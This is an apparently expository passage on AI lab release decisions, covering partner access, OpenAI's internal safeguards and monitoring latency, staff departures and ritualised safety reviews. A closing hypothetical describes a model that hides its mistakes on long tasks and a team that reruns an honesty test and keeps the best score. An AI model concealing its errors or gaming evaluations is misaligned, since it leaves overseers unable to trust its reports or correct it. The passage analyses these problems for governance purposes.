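A lab can satisfy eager builders without a general release by giving the model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This does little to correct builders who are too optimistic, however. The lab also has to choose who gets a powerful tool first, and happy partners may make the builders keener on a public launch.

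Letting colleagues use a model is another substitute for release, if the lab can make it safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if it detects that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research work, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

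Deciding to give the order could take much longer. In August, OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring picked up concerning activity. Staff then have half an hour to rule out a false alarm, so an hour could pass before the 35 seconds began. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors, which is a lot for a lab that is short of chips.

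### If refused builders leave

A lab that refuses a release may lose the people it most wants to keep, as Google lost LaMDA's builders. Google could have handled the refusal better. There is no sign that it told the team which test the model had to pass to be released. A builder who knows that a model needs to block 99% of attacks can work on that, and so has less reason to leave and start a company than one who hears only that the lab isn't comfortable.

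Criteria, credit and partner access might persuade some builders to stay, but nobody has measured how many. Releasing everything the keenest builders want might also drive away people like Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic because he thought the whole race was too dangerous. And if a lab gives in to one threat to resign, it encourages other staff to make the same threat.

Builders who are refused a release can still take their knowledge to a less careful company. Rules that bind every lab would help, but SB 53 requires only large developers to publish a framework, so a startup founded by people who had just quit might not have to publish one for years.

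### When sign-off becomes a ritual

Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations can carry out risk management for its own sake, without reducing any risk. They say this applies to much of the auditing and documentation of AI models, because people do it without checking whether it makes outcomes safer. In its framework, for example, Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but Stelling and colleagues found that these covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that everyone had followed the procedure even if the model was dangerous.

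A written procedure can also stay the same while the people who carry it out change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI still has the team that assessed its models' catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team still exists. Outsiders can't tell who is right by reading the company's framework.

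A lab can test whether its review is just a formality by planting known flaws in the evidence and seeing how many the reviewers find. Counting refusals is a worse test, because a good review may lead teams to fix problems before they ask for approval. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and reviewers never reject a safe one. If they catch only 20% of the dangerous models, a model they approve still has about an 8% chance of being dangerous. If they catch 90%, the chance falls to about 1%. The exercise takes up reviewers' time, but the lab learns whether it can rely on their approval.

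### A model that passes 18 of its 20 tests

A hypothetical lab wants to sell an assistant for long office tasks. It sets 20 tests before training, and the finished model passes all but two. One requires the model's safeguards to block at least 99% of experts' attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and they block 97%. The other requires the model to report its mistakes in at least 95% of long tasks, and it does so in 91%. The team points out that the model passed 90% of the tests and that a rival will launch in six weeks.

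The lab treated every test as a minimum requirement, so the 18 passes can't make up for the two failures. The failures are also worse than they sound, because the safeguards let through 3% of attacks instead of 1%, three times as many.

The builders estimate a 3% chance of serious harm in the first year, and outside assessors estimate 7%. The average is 5%, above the lab's limit of 4%. An engineer also reports, through a channel her manager doesn't control, that the team ran the honesty test four times and kept the best result. The people deciding on the release throw out that result and ask someone else to run the test once, which gives a score of 88%.

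Partner access would solve only one of the problems. Carefully chosen companies are unlikely to want help with a cyberattack, so the weak safeguards matter less. But a model that hides its mistakes will hide them from partners and staff too. The lab therefore lets partners use the model for short tasks that a person can check, keeps it off long tasks everywhere, including in its own offices, and gives the team two months to fix both faults. The builders' bonuses don't change, and they get credit for publishing what they learn about the honesty problem, but two of them still leave for the rival.

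Suppose a lab is delaying a model because its safeguards are weak and it is sometimes dishonest, and a rival launches a model that gives attackers just as much help. Waiting to fix the safeguards now prevents less harm, because attackers can use the rival's model instead. But the rival's launch doesn't make the lab's own model more honest. The lab should decide before training which failures a competitor's launch could excuse, because after a launch its builders will be tempted to say it excuses both.
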